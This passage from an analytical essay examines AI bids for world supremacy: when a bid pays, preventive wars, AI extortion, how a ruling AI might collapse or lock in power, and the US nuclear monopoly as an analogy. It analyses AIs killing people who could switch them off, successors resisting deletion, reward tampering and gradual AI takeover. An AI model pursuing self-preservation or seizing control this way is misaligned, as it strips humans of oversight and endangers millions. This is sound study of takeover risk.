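These values leave out harm to anyone else, unless the bidder cares about it. On the illustrative values used earlier for the world as a whole, an attempt that must end in either success or a near miss is worth making only if its chance of success is above 60%. A desperate bidder that needs only a 10% chance of success would therefore make many attempts that the world would be better off without, even if it were trying to build something good.

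The formula assumes that the bidder weighs gains and losses consistently, which many humans don't and AIs might not. It also uses the bidder's estimate of *p* without correcting it for error. But it does explain why a bid can become more likely even when the potential bidder gets no stronger.

### Why a weaker bidder may kill more people

A bidder with a decisive advantage has little military need to kill anyone. It might disable its opponents' weapons, take over their communications and present the world with a settled result. A weaker bidder can't do this, so it has to rely on methods that need little precision or control, such as releasing a pathogen or wrecking power grids. Destroying an opponent's ability to respond is often easier than taking over that ability intact.

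The war is also likely to last longer when the sides are closer in strength, and the defenders' weapons kill people too. If an AI's survival depends on nobody finding and switching off its computers, it has a reason to attack anyone who could. A much stronger AI could leave these people alone because they wouldn't threaten its survival.

Deaths probably rise with the bidder's strength at first, since a very weak bidder would be stopped before it killed many people, and fall only once the bidder can win quickly. The comparison covers only deaths during the bid. An AI that wins without a fight might still kill everybody later because it has another use for the planet.

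The death toll would depend mainly on the weapons used. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin ranks war as the biggest threat from the misuse of very powerful AI. He rates its severity as high and its plausibility as moderate, partly because new technologies have so often proved destructive through war. He considers AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks the most worrying weapons in the near term, followed by autonomous drones, automated command systems and faster weapons research. New kinds of nuclear weapon, nanotechnology and weapons in orbit come later. In his illustrative "60 Second War", a Chinese invasion of Taiwan during an AI arms race sets off a conflict that does more damage than a nuclear war could. Martin says his ratings rest on intuition rather than rigorous analysis, and they are best read as a list of what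 to investigate.

A contested bid that killed hundreds of millions of people would be far worse than plain failure on almost any moral view. Whether it would be worse than a flawed singleton depends largely on whether civilisation recovers. Sotala warns that even a catastrophe that humanity survives could lead to what Bostrom and colleagues call "global turbulence", in which existing institutions are challenged and long-term planning becomes harder. Another AI project might then get out of control and do even more damage.

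### How rivals come to attack first

The bidder may not be the one who starts the fighting. War destroys things that both sides want, so two states that agree on who would win should prefer to divide the prize accordingly without fighting. In a 1995 article, Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that each side has private knowledge of its own strength and a motive to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war, but one of them will later be able to gain by breaking the deal.

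A shift in power can create this kind of commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2006 article by the political scientist Robert Powell as the standard example of bargaining that ends in conflict for this reason, even when both sides have complete information.

Suppose two states share resources worth 100 this year and 100 next year. Whoever wins a war now takes everything in both years, and each side loses 20 by fighting. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance next year, when its rival will have much better AI. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to the declining state. If it keeps the peace, the rival can give it at most 100 this year. Next year it will be too weak to demand anything, since a war would then be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 to it. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to the declining state, less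 than the 120 it expects from war, so it attacks.

Both sides could do better than war. If the rival gave up everything this year and 40 next year, the declining state would get 140 and the rival 60, instead of 120 and 40. But once the rival is stronger, it has no reason to hand over the 40, and the declining state knows this in advance.

Advanced AI could make the problem unusually severe because the shift in power might be so large. Patell and Guest call it "trampling" when a country uses a decisive advantage to threaten another's survival. A state that fears this may accept even a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. The stronger side's good behaviour today is little reassurance, because it has never had that much power. Its leaders may also be replaced, or come to want dominance once it is within reach. A financial penalty that would hurt now might be trivial after years of rapid growth.

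A bidder could provoke an attack without being a government. Patell and Guest mention AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. It was made by DeepMind, a British company owned by the American group Alphabet. Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company that only wanted to build a useful product could therefore look to another country as if it were leading a bid for supremacy.

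Leaders' beliefs about the technology may matter more than what it can do. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In it, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming first strike could lead to preventive attacks even if such a strike is impossible. Miles Brundage likewise warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. They disagree with a third contributor, Sarah Kreps, more about speed than about this danger. Kreps thinks the main risk comes from a long, ambiguous period before AGI in which states misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it encourages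 everyone to cut corners.

An attack doesn't have to start a war. Mueller includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination among the options, and the victim may not be able to tell who was responsible. Data centres are also easy to damage more directly. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage would deter states from bidding for supremacy. But even a limited attack may escalate if a nuclear power considers the targeted project vital.

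### How likely a preventive war over AI is

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) claims that a state racing to superintelligence runs a significant risk of war between great powers unless its adversaries don't realise how important superintelligence is, the project stays secret, or the adversaries think they can win the race themselves. The paper argues that anyone who favours racing already assumes that adversaries understand the stakes, and that a project of the necessary size would be almost impossible to hide. That leaves the third condition, a close race, which the state is far from certain to win. On this view, adversaries are most tempted to attack when the state has a comfortable lead.

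An analysis from RAND, an American research organisation, is more sceptical. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of the factors that lead to preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop somebody else from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* presents the same conclusion.

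This second finding is easy to overlook because most discussions of preventive attack are about the country that is behind. A monopolist can attack from a position of strength and knows what it would lose if a rival caught up, while the country that is behind has to bet on a technology that doesn't exist yet, against an opponent that may already be stronger. But a monopoly doesn't make war inevitable, since the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union when only America had nuclear weapons.

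According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. Patell and Guest explain that doubt could help because a state might not be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it to trample others. If its leaders gave each of these an independent 50% chance, they would see only a 1 in 8 chance of being trampled.

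Rivals considering a preventive attack face the same kind of threshold as a bidder. Suppose that a successful attack would only restore their safety, and that a failed one would be as bad for them as the trampling they fear. If they were certain to be trampled, any chance of success would justify an attack. If the chance of being trampled were 1 in 8, they would need a chance of success above 87.5%. Their leaders may also expect to catch up later, which would give them more reason to wait.

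According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, the AI race will make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Explaining the stakes to policymakers might therefore make them more inclined to attack, although leaving them ignorant is also dangerous.

RAND's reasoning seems a better guide to whether leaders would choose war than a general claim that racing causes it, since starting a war with a nuclear power has always been an extreme step. But RAND's judgement isn't based on any previous case of a country getting AGI. A low probability of war is also only partly reassuring, because a 1% chance of a war that kills a billion people amounts to ten million expected deaths, the same number as Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe.

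### What partial control would be like

Even a bidder with an enormous lead might have to stop at the borders of nuclear-armed states. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent, for several practical reasons. The attacker can't test its plan under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. If he is right, a country could have overwhelming economic and conventional military superiority and still be unable to invade a nuclear-armed rival safely. It might still dominate the rest of the world, and in that case a strong bid would be more likely to lead to partial control than to a singleton.

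How people fare under a bidder with partial control depends a lot on who rules and how. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence powerful enough to give a state an international advantage would also give those who control it unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to survive. Partial control could therefore mean oppression for most of humanity. But people would still have some remedies that a bad singleton would remove, such as emigration. A partial victory is also less likely than a complete one to make the bidder's mistakes permanent, provided that the rivals are any better and the standoff doesn't end in war.

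The standoff itself is dangerous because a rival that survived one bid will expect another, and the dominant power will suspect that rival of planning revenge. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated nuclear decision-making might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch. Such systems leave less time to correct a false alarm, and frontier AI has proved vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces.

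Small differences in annual risk add up if a standoff lasts. Suppose a world of several roughly equal powers has a 0.3% chance of catastrophic war each year, while a half-conquered world has a 1% chance. Over a century, the first has about a 26% chance of at least one such war and the second about a 63% chance. These rates are not based on data, and partial control could even be safer if it reduced the number of states able to start a war. But a bid that stops halfway brings much of the harm of building a singleton without the main benefit, global coordination. Fearon's greatest worry, that AGI will put weapons of mass destruction into the hands of individuals and small groups, would be harder to deal with in a world of hostile blocs that refuse to share intelligence.

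The surviving powers could also be AIs, each controlling its own territory, factories and weapons. War between them might kill huge numbers of people even if none of the AIs was hostile to humans, just as wars between kings killed farmers. Rendall and colleagues mention some grounds for hope. Advanced AI might be less prone to misperception than human leaders, and it might let states make commitments they can't break. Such commitments would solve the problem in the two-state example above, because the rising state could bind itself to hand over the 40. But they can also be used to do harm.

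### When threats fail

A blackmailer loses little by making a threat if the target gives in. If the target refuses, carrying out the threat is usually a pure loss, so a human blackmailer will often back down. An AI that can commit in advance to carrying out its threats doesn't have this weakness. Its threats are more credible, but it carries them out when the target refuses.

Suppose an AI would gain 50 if its rival gave in and would lose 5 by carrying out its threat. If *q* is the chance that the rival gives in, the threat is worth making when 50*q* is greater than 5(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* is above 1 in 11. The AI might therefore make a threat that it expected to carry out nine times in ten, and its calculation wouldn't include the victims' losses.

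The rival can protect itself by committing never to give in to threats. If it commits first and the other AI knows this, making the threat is pointless. But if both sides commit before learning what the other has done, neither can back down, and the threatened harm happens although nobody wanted it. That harm could be extreme, because the most effective threat against someone who cares about suffering may be to create a great deal of it. For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk has made bargaining failures between AIs one of its main research subjects.

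Extortion is one respect in which partial control could be worse than a singleton with alien aims. A paperclip maximizer that ruled everything would have nobody to extort, but one with a compassionate rival might have a reason to cause suffering as a means of pressure. Nobody knows whether AIs would behave this way. Highly capable AIs might foresee the problem and agree on rules to prevent it, but they would have to do so before either side had committed itself.

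### Whether trade would pay better than conquest

Some critics doubt that powerful agents would fight for supremacy. They point out that rich people seldom make their money by robbing poor people, and that most states don't try to conquer their weaker neighbours, because violence is more wasteful than trade and law. An AI that is far more productive than any human could become immensely wealthy by selling its work. It would also have a reason to respect other people's property, because newer AIs will one day make it obsolete, and it will then benefit from laws that protect those who can no longer compete.

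In the formula, these critics claim that *S* is high. If an AI can get 80% of what it wants by lawful means and would lose everything in a failed bid, a bid is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 80%. The AI would also have to prefer an uncertain takeover to every peaceful plan it can think of. The objection is therefore strongest when the bidder is powerful but could easily lose, which is the situation that produces contested bids. This is a good reason to expect fewer such bids than Sotala's scenario might suggest.

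The trade argument is less convincing for an AI that could win almost without risk. Law restrains the strong because somebody else can enforce it, and people whose labour is nearly worthless may have little to offer in trade. Much stronger groups have many times taken land or resources from weaker ones, even when the stronger group was politically divided. Defenders of the argument reply that people would still own capital and receive pensions, and that AIs would hesitate to weaken property rights they also depend on. This could work if many AIs of similar strength keep one another in check, but it offers little protection if they agree to change the rules.

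The argument also depends on the AI being allowed to keep what it earns. A company that owns an AI will normally take its income and may replace it within a year. That AI has no property or lawful future to protect, so its *S* may be close to zero however well the rest of the economy does. A state that expects a rival to overpower it is in a similar position, even if both have gained from trade for decades.

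Peaceful competition may not leave power widely spread either. In another of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments voluntarily hand over one function after another to AIs because the AIs are profitable and good at the work. People eventually depend on the AIs too much to take the decisions back. There is no war, and each step may benefit everyone involved. This could be much better than a contested bid if the AIs use their position well, but if they don't, humanity will have given up control without ever having a clear moment to resist.

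## How bad a singleton that later breaks down would be

A bidder that wins outright still has to stay in power. If it later loses its supremacy, the world may return to several independent powers, but they will not be the same powers as before, and they may be less able to manage without a ruler. Nobody has seen a singleton collapse, so arguments about how it would happen rely on dictatorships that ruled part of the world and on reasoning about hypothetical machines.

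### How a ruling AI could stop working

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, list ways an AI that already rules the world could malfunction or halt. They think this is improbable and expect the danger from AI to peak earlier, between the first self-improving AI and the takeover.

Some of the causes are technical. A program's possible states multiply as it grows more complex, so a ruling AI would become difficult and eventually impossible to test. An AI that keeps rewriting its own code could add a bug with every new version. It may also have to restart to install the changes, and could lose control of its surroundings during the restart. Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI that has rivals to choose riskier ways of improving itself. If so, a singleton that won a close race might be more likely to break down than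 one that could take its time.

Other failures would look more like a civil war. If an AI builds a successor, tests it and decides to delete it, the successor may resist, and it would have roughly the same resources as the original. Robots on distant space expeditions might rebel, because orders from the centre would take too long to arrive. A less centralised AI, built more like the Internet, might survive bugs better, but its parts would be more likely to fight each other.

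A ruling AI might also encounter what Turchin and Denkenberger call a "philosophical landmine", an idea that makes it halt, go into an endless loop or become dangerous. It might conclude that its goals are arbitrary because no observation can prove a goal right. It might calculate that the universe will end whatever it does, so a goal like making humans immortal is unachievable. Or it might learn to increase its own reward signal directly and stop pursuing anything else. Eurisko, a self-improving program from the 1980s, had a milder version of this last problem when one of its rules tampered with the program's internal measure of usefulness.

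Apart from Eurisko, these are mostly imagined cases. People have had the same philosophical worries for centuries and have generally carried on, and an AI capable of conquering the world would probably have encountered many strange ideas already. But Turchin and Denkenberger don't show a calculation for their low probability either.

### Succession, division and stagnation

Human rulers die, and their successors may want something else. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers this the main weakness of totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Stalin's eventual successor, Nikita Khrushchev, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. After Mao, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and moved towards a market economy. The leaders who removed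 Khrushchev suppressed discussion of Stalin's crimes, but they gradually ran out of reliable veterans of Stalin's time. In 1985 the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms snowballed, and the Soviet Union disintegrated six years later.

The heirs to a singleton would be competing for control of the world rather than one country, and no foreign government could mediate or shelter the losers. If each candidate controlled some of the army, or some of the AI systems that had replaced it, a disputed succession could become a world war. Caplan also repeats George Orwell's argument that hostile states help sustain each other's ideological fervour. A world regime would have no foreign enemy to unite its leaders, so it might be more prone to internal division than the regimes he studied.

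Stagnation is less dangerous for a singleton than for an ordinary state, since nobody can overtake it, but it can still leave the singleton unable to cope with a new disease or a worsening climate. Totalitarian governments have been bad at spotting disasters because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Such governments can be effective once they take a problem seriously, as Stalin did when he made nuclear weapons the top priority of the Soviet economy. A singleton run this way might therefore survive the disasters its leaders worried about but be destroyed by one that people were afraid to report.

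### Why the world could be worse off than before the attempt

If a ruling AI halts, everything it controls may halt too. Turchin and Denkenberger mention critical infrastructure, brain implants and the defences against other AIs. Some machines, such as military drones, might instead keep running without supervision and start wars. The more advanced the singleton, the more dangerous its breakdown could be.

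A human world government could leave people just as dependent. Suppose it has abolished national armies, merged the central banks and put all vaccine factories under one authority. After a collapse, whoever commands the nearest garrison may hold the only serious weapons in the region. The alliances and nuclear deterrents that once discouraged attacks would no longer exist, and new states would have to settle their borders during the emergency. If machines had run the farms and power grids for two generations, few people would know how to run them by hand. When a single country collapses today, others can send food and engineers or take in refugees, but there may be nobody left to help if the whole world depends on the system that failed.

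The loss from a breakdown can outweigh everything the singleton achieved. Suppose the earlier illustrative values of 100 for success and 40 for not trying are per century, and a century between breakdown and recovery is worth 10. Compared with not trying, each century of good rule then gains 60, and each century before recovery loses 30. A singleton that lasts one century does more harm than good if recovery takes more than two. If the world never recovers, the losses eventually exceed the gains from even a thousand years of good rule, for anyone who gives the distant future equal weight.

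These figures could easily be too pessimistic. A singleton might leave behind better medicine, a common language or habits of cooperation, and the recovery might be quick. How much people depend on a singleton also varies a lot with its design. A world government that left each region able to feed and govern itself would do far less damage when it fell than an AI that ran every pump and hospital. But much of a singleton's appeal is that it can remove independent armies and dangerous laboratories, which makes a later collapse more dangerous because people no longer have their own means of defence.

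### Why a world dictatorship might outlast earlier ones

The worst totalitarian regimes didn't last long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years. Caplan asks whether this was inherent or just luck, and concludes that these regimes could have lasted much longer. Only a crushing military defeat removed the Nazis. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition, and he could probably have ruled for life if he had listened to his generals, who wanted a less aggressive foreign policy.

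Caplan argues that totalitarianism ended in the Soviet Union and Maoist China because new leaders were no longer willing to accept the loss of lives and wealth, not because the systems had proved unworkable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began.

They lost their commitment partly because freer countries existed. News that people elsewhere were richer and happier leaked in, and senior officials were especially likely to see this for themselves. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it would fall behind, and stronger neighbours might eventually be able to remove it at little risk. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A regime has to either expose its future leaders to demoralising influences or become dangerously weak.

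A world regime would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, and it could stop progress without losing a war. Stagnation might even make it safer, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens the regime". The regime might also use brain scans or genetic tests to keep sceptics out of the leadership. Caplan thinks that better surveillance of the public would matter less, because totalitarian regimes could already keep their populations in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

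A ruler who did not age might never need a successor. Caplan believes that Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had stayed healthy. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule for only about four more years without ageing. The two claims are compatible because most dictators are less secure than Stalin was.

Caplan admits that he has few cases to go on, and that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc basically counts as a single case. He gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one. He acknowledges that these figures involve guesswork. The 25% combines the chance that a world government becomes totalitarian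 with the chance that it then lasts, so it doesn't show how durable he thinks such a regime would be.

Having no rivals removes only some of the causes of collapse. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a regime would also have to eliminate internal resistance and political and social change, and considers this difficult. Caplan's own historical account supports this, since the leaders who moderated the Soviet and Chinese systems came from inside the ruling parties.

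### Whether AI could keep a singleton stable for millions of years

Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his discussion was hand-wavy and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) tried to make the technical case in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that if AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and a ruling institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, that institution could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions, whether its goals were good or bad.

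Such an institution would need to remember what its founders wanted. Nobody today can ask the writers of the Bible about a moral problem raised by a new technology. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds that understood the original aims and consult them about new cases. It could protect this information by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy has an independent 1 in 100 chance of an error, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 1 time in 3,400, and a majority of five about 1 time in 100,000. Spreading the copies around the world would prevent a single earthquake from destroying them all.

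The institution would also need loyal workers. Human officials have ambitions of their own, and they grow old and die. AIs could do all the essential work, which would remove the risk of a coup by the army or the police. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that no one yet knows how to give AI reliable goals, but they think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem, because human-level AI would be enough and the institution could ban any competing AI, which would let it use slow and expensive safety methods.

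An AI that was loyal at first might still change as it learned about the world. The institution could regularly reset its AIs to an earlier, tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders and see whether they agreed. If an argument kept changing the AIs' values, the institution could stop them from encountering it or, in the extreme case, halt philosophy and technology altogether. These methods would deal with most of Turchin and Denkenberger's landmines, provided that the institution noticed the problem before the AI acted on it.

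Rebels would face a power that controlled far more AIs than there were people. It could assign an AI to watch each person, although Finnveden and his co-authors think it would probably need only to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. Natural disasters would be a smaller threat. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an estimate that the chance of a natural existential catastrophe this century is about 1 in 10,000. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving it for a million years. An AI civilisation should do better, because it wouldn't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power through years of darkness after an asteroid impact.

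They name three limits that even a dominant institution might not overcome: a stronger alien civilisation, the exhaustion of usable resources, and a physical event that disrupts the whole universe. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) argues from similar cases that no singleton could prevent every threat to itself, which Bostrom's definition requires. This is a fair point about the definition, but it doesn't help people living under a tyranny that might last until the stars burn out.

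Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about whether AI values would drift than about storing information or defeating rebels. They also worry that a cyberattack could do more damage if power were centralised than if it were divided. Setting aliens aside, they consider it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if somebody put in enough effort, but they don't estimate how likely anyone is to do so.

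A near miss might also fail to meet their conditions. A bidder that won by a narrow margin might have no time to test its AIs, and might still depend on human soldiers. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that an institution could start out stable enough to last a few decades and gradually become more stable. It would then be most likely to collapse in its early years. Suppose a new singleton has a 2% chance of collapsing each year. If that never changes, it has a 13% chance of lasting a century. If the risk instead halves every ten years, it has about a two in three chance of never collapsing. These rates are invented, but they show that a singleton could be fragile at first and still have a good chance of lasting almost indefinitely.

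A later collapse is less likely but may do more harm. Many people would still remember how to run a country or a power station after ten years, but perhaps nobody would after two hundred.

### When a short life is a mercy

A good singleton that lasts can keep preventing wars and give people centuries to correct its smaller mistakes, but a flawed one keeps its mistakes for just as long. Caplan notes that even under the Khmer Rouge, which killed a larger share of its population than any other totalitarian regime, three-quarters of Cambodians were still alive after three years. But he suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

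On the illustrative scale, a cruel singleton might be worth −20 a century. Its collapse would be an improvement even if the world then stayed in ruins forever, at 10 a century. The world would still be much worse off than if nobody had made the attempt, because it could have had 40. The collapse of a comfortable singleton is harder to judge. Its subjects could lose their safety and perhaps their lives, while any benefit from reopening the future would go mostly to people born much later.

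How bad the outcome is also depends on how the singleton's rule ends. Stalin's death brought relief to millions of people, and the Soviet state went on running the railways and paying pensions. A singleton could end as gently if a better successor took over its administration intact, or if it handed power back to regions that could already govern themselves. If it stops functioning or splits into armed factions, its former subjects could face famine and war even though they are rid of a tyrant. They might also face another attempt to build a singleton, since the first would have shown that it could be done and may have left the necessary weapons behind.

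Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few accepted sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. People could then remove a bad government without destroying the systems they depend on to survive. Building such an institution might require some of the same techniques as locking in fixed values, so a founder who knew how to protect voting permanently might also know how to abolish it.

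## What past bids for world supremacy and world government led to

No bid has come close to producing a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Even the British Empire, the largest ever, covered only about a quarter of the world's land and always had rivals that could threaten it. The cases below are therefore partial analogies. They include an advantage that the United States mostly left unused, attempts to build world institutions by negotiation, and wars by rulers who wanted to dominate a continent or more. Napoleon and the Axis leaders weren't trying to build anything most people would call a good singleton, so their wars were not near misses in the sense used here. But they give an idea of how much harm a contested bid does and how other powers react.

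### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that a state may have had a decisive strategic advantage in this period, or been able to get one, but did not use it to create a singleton. He writes that the United States could have tried to create one by building bombs as fast as possible and threatening to destroy the nuclear programme of any country that started one. It could also have used its arsenal as a bargaining chip to negotiate a stronger United Nations, with no vetoes and sole control of nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article that repeats this account, gives both approaches a fair chance of success.

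The American nuclear arsenal was very small at first. A table by Gartner, *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, lists 6 weapons in 1945, 11 in 1946, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. The American government's own figures, released in 1993 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, are lower, at 9 for 1946, 13 for 1947, 50 for 1948 and 170 for 1949. The bombs were also hard to use. Each weighed over five tons, and the website Weapons and Warfare reports that trained technicians needed almost a day to assemble one. In 1948 only about thirty American bombers could carry them.

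Hardly anyone knew these numbers. The Federation's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) recounts a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon asked, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" McMahon was the main author of the law that had put nuclear weapons under civilian control, but he said that only the atomic energy commissioners, high-ranking officers and a few others could answer. If Congress had debated a war to exploit the monopoly, most of its members would have had no idea how many bombs there were.

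### Calls for an ultimatum or a first strike

Several prominent people wanted to use the US nuclear monopoly before it ended. The mathematician John von Neumann thought war with the Soviet Union was inevitable if it built a nuclear arsenal, so he recommended attacking first. The essay *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* quotes him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

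From 1945 to 1947, the philosopher Bertrand Russell publicly argued that the Western powers should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy or joined a world government. Under his proposal, it could remain socialist but would lose the right to arm itself and make war. Russell is often said to have agreed with von Neumann, but according to *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994), he never called for an unconditional attack. In a private letter in September 1945, he wrote that only an American war on Russia, followed by a world empire, could save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating it.

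Russell thought the Soviets would probably give in to a threat of war. If they didn't, the war would at least come while only one side had atomic bombs, and it might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin". He became less confident in 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet opposition to international control. In March he still supported the threat but didn't say whether he thought it would work. In May he endorsed it again in a private letter, although he now expected that the Soviets would not yield without war. By November his main public recommendation was to strengthen the Western alliance and hope to deter an attack.

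Perkins argues that there is an important moral difference between making a threat you expect to work and making one you expect to have to carry out. Douglas Lackey had objected that an ultimatum demanding the end of Soviet sovereignty was practically a call for war. Perkins replies that the Soviets would have kept most of their sovereignty, and that accepting arms control is very different from losing a nuclear war. His distinction is less helpful for judging the policy than for judging Russell, because the same ultimatum could have led to a world government or a contested bid, depending on Stalin's answer. Russell himself reversed his guess about that answer within about six months.

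Perkins is harsher on the American military. Citing a 1987 book by Michio Kaku and Daniel Axelrod, he lists BROILER and TROJAN among secret Pentagon plans for surprise nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union. Other historians usually treat these as contingency plans for a war the Soviets had started. Armed forces plan for wars they don't intend to start, so the plans are weak evidence that the United States came close to a first strike.

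### Whether the United States could have won

In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online guide to Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities with its first few nuclear weapons and quickly building more. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a huge area, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. He thought losing a few more cities wouldn't have crippled it and might have led it to overrun the rest of Europe.

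American planners shared some of his doubts. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a full atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. They concluded that the offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, or stop its army from advancing into western Europe and the Middle East. The American nuclear monopoly also didn't deter Soviet leaders from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

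The United States seems to have had a major strategic advantage in these years, but not a decisive one. An attack in 1947 would probably have become a contested bid, with Soviet cities in ruins and a long land war in Europe. This is a judgement, and the Americans might have done better by putting everything into bomb production from 1945. Their lead also kept growing for a while after the monopoly ended. Gartner lists 369 American weapons for 1950, when the Soviets had only a handful, so the best opportunity may have come slightly later. Even then, a lasting victory would have meant keeping every other country from building a bomb, perhaps by occupying or inspecting much of the world for decades.

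### Why it held back

Bostrom suggests several reasons why people with a decisive advantage might not use it. Most people and states are risk-averse, so they would refuse a gamble with even chances of ruling the world and being destroyed. They may also be unsure how strong they are. People who seize power together also have to worry about each other. If 60 people in a group of 100 can seize power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 may later be able to seize it from the remaining 25. Bostrom also writes that conquering the world by nuclear war would have taken an almost unthinkable moral, human and economic toll, even when only the United States had nuclear weapons. He thinks a superintelligent AI might have none of these reasons for restraint.

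*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* offers a simpler guess, that killing millions of people would have been politically unacceptable when nobody could call it self-defence. In April 1950 a secret American strategy paper, NSC-68, rejected preventive war on similar moral grounds, but it also doubted that atomic attacks alone would force a surrender. If American leaders held back partly because they didn't expect to win, we can learn little from their restraint about what a state would do with a decisive advantage.

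The world they left in place was dangerous. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, and the two superpowers came close to war over Cuba in 1962. A supporter of preventive war could say that humanity was lucky. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a preventive war would have killed 20 million people, and that the Cold War carried a 10% chance of a nuclear war killing 500 million. The expected toll of holding back would then be 50 million, and a preventive war would save lives on average if it had more than a 40% chance of removing the danger. Other numbers could easily reverse this conclusion. The case for attacking depends on a good chance of success as well as on the danger of holding back, and the Harmon committee's findings make it hard to believe that the chance was good.

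### The Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to negotiate. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes seven proposals for international control of atomic energy made between July 1944 and June 1946, beginning with those of the physicist Niels Bohr.

The American plan was based on the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, written by a group of advisers to the State Department. They didn't think inspectors could enforce a simple ban on atomic bombs, because the same plants could make fuel for power stations and material for bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and thorium mines, run all the dangerous plants, and spread those plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and would have plants of their own with which to respond.

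In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. He added automatic punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use a veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones in stages, and only once the new system was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order five days later. All countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss enforcement, and the veto would remain. The Soviets objected that Baruch's plan would leave the Americans with bombs while everyone else opened their territory to outsiders. They also expected Western countries to outvote them in the new authority, which would have owned mines and factories inside their planned economy. The Americans objected that Gromyko's ban had no reliable way to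 catch cheats. Each government wanted the other to take the irreversible step first, which is a version of the commitment problem that can lead rivals to war.

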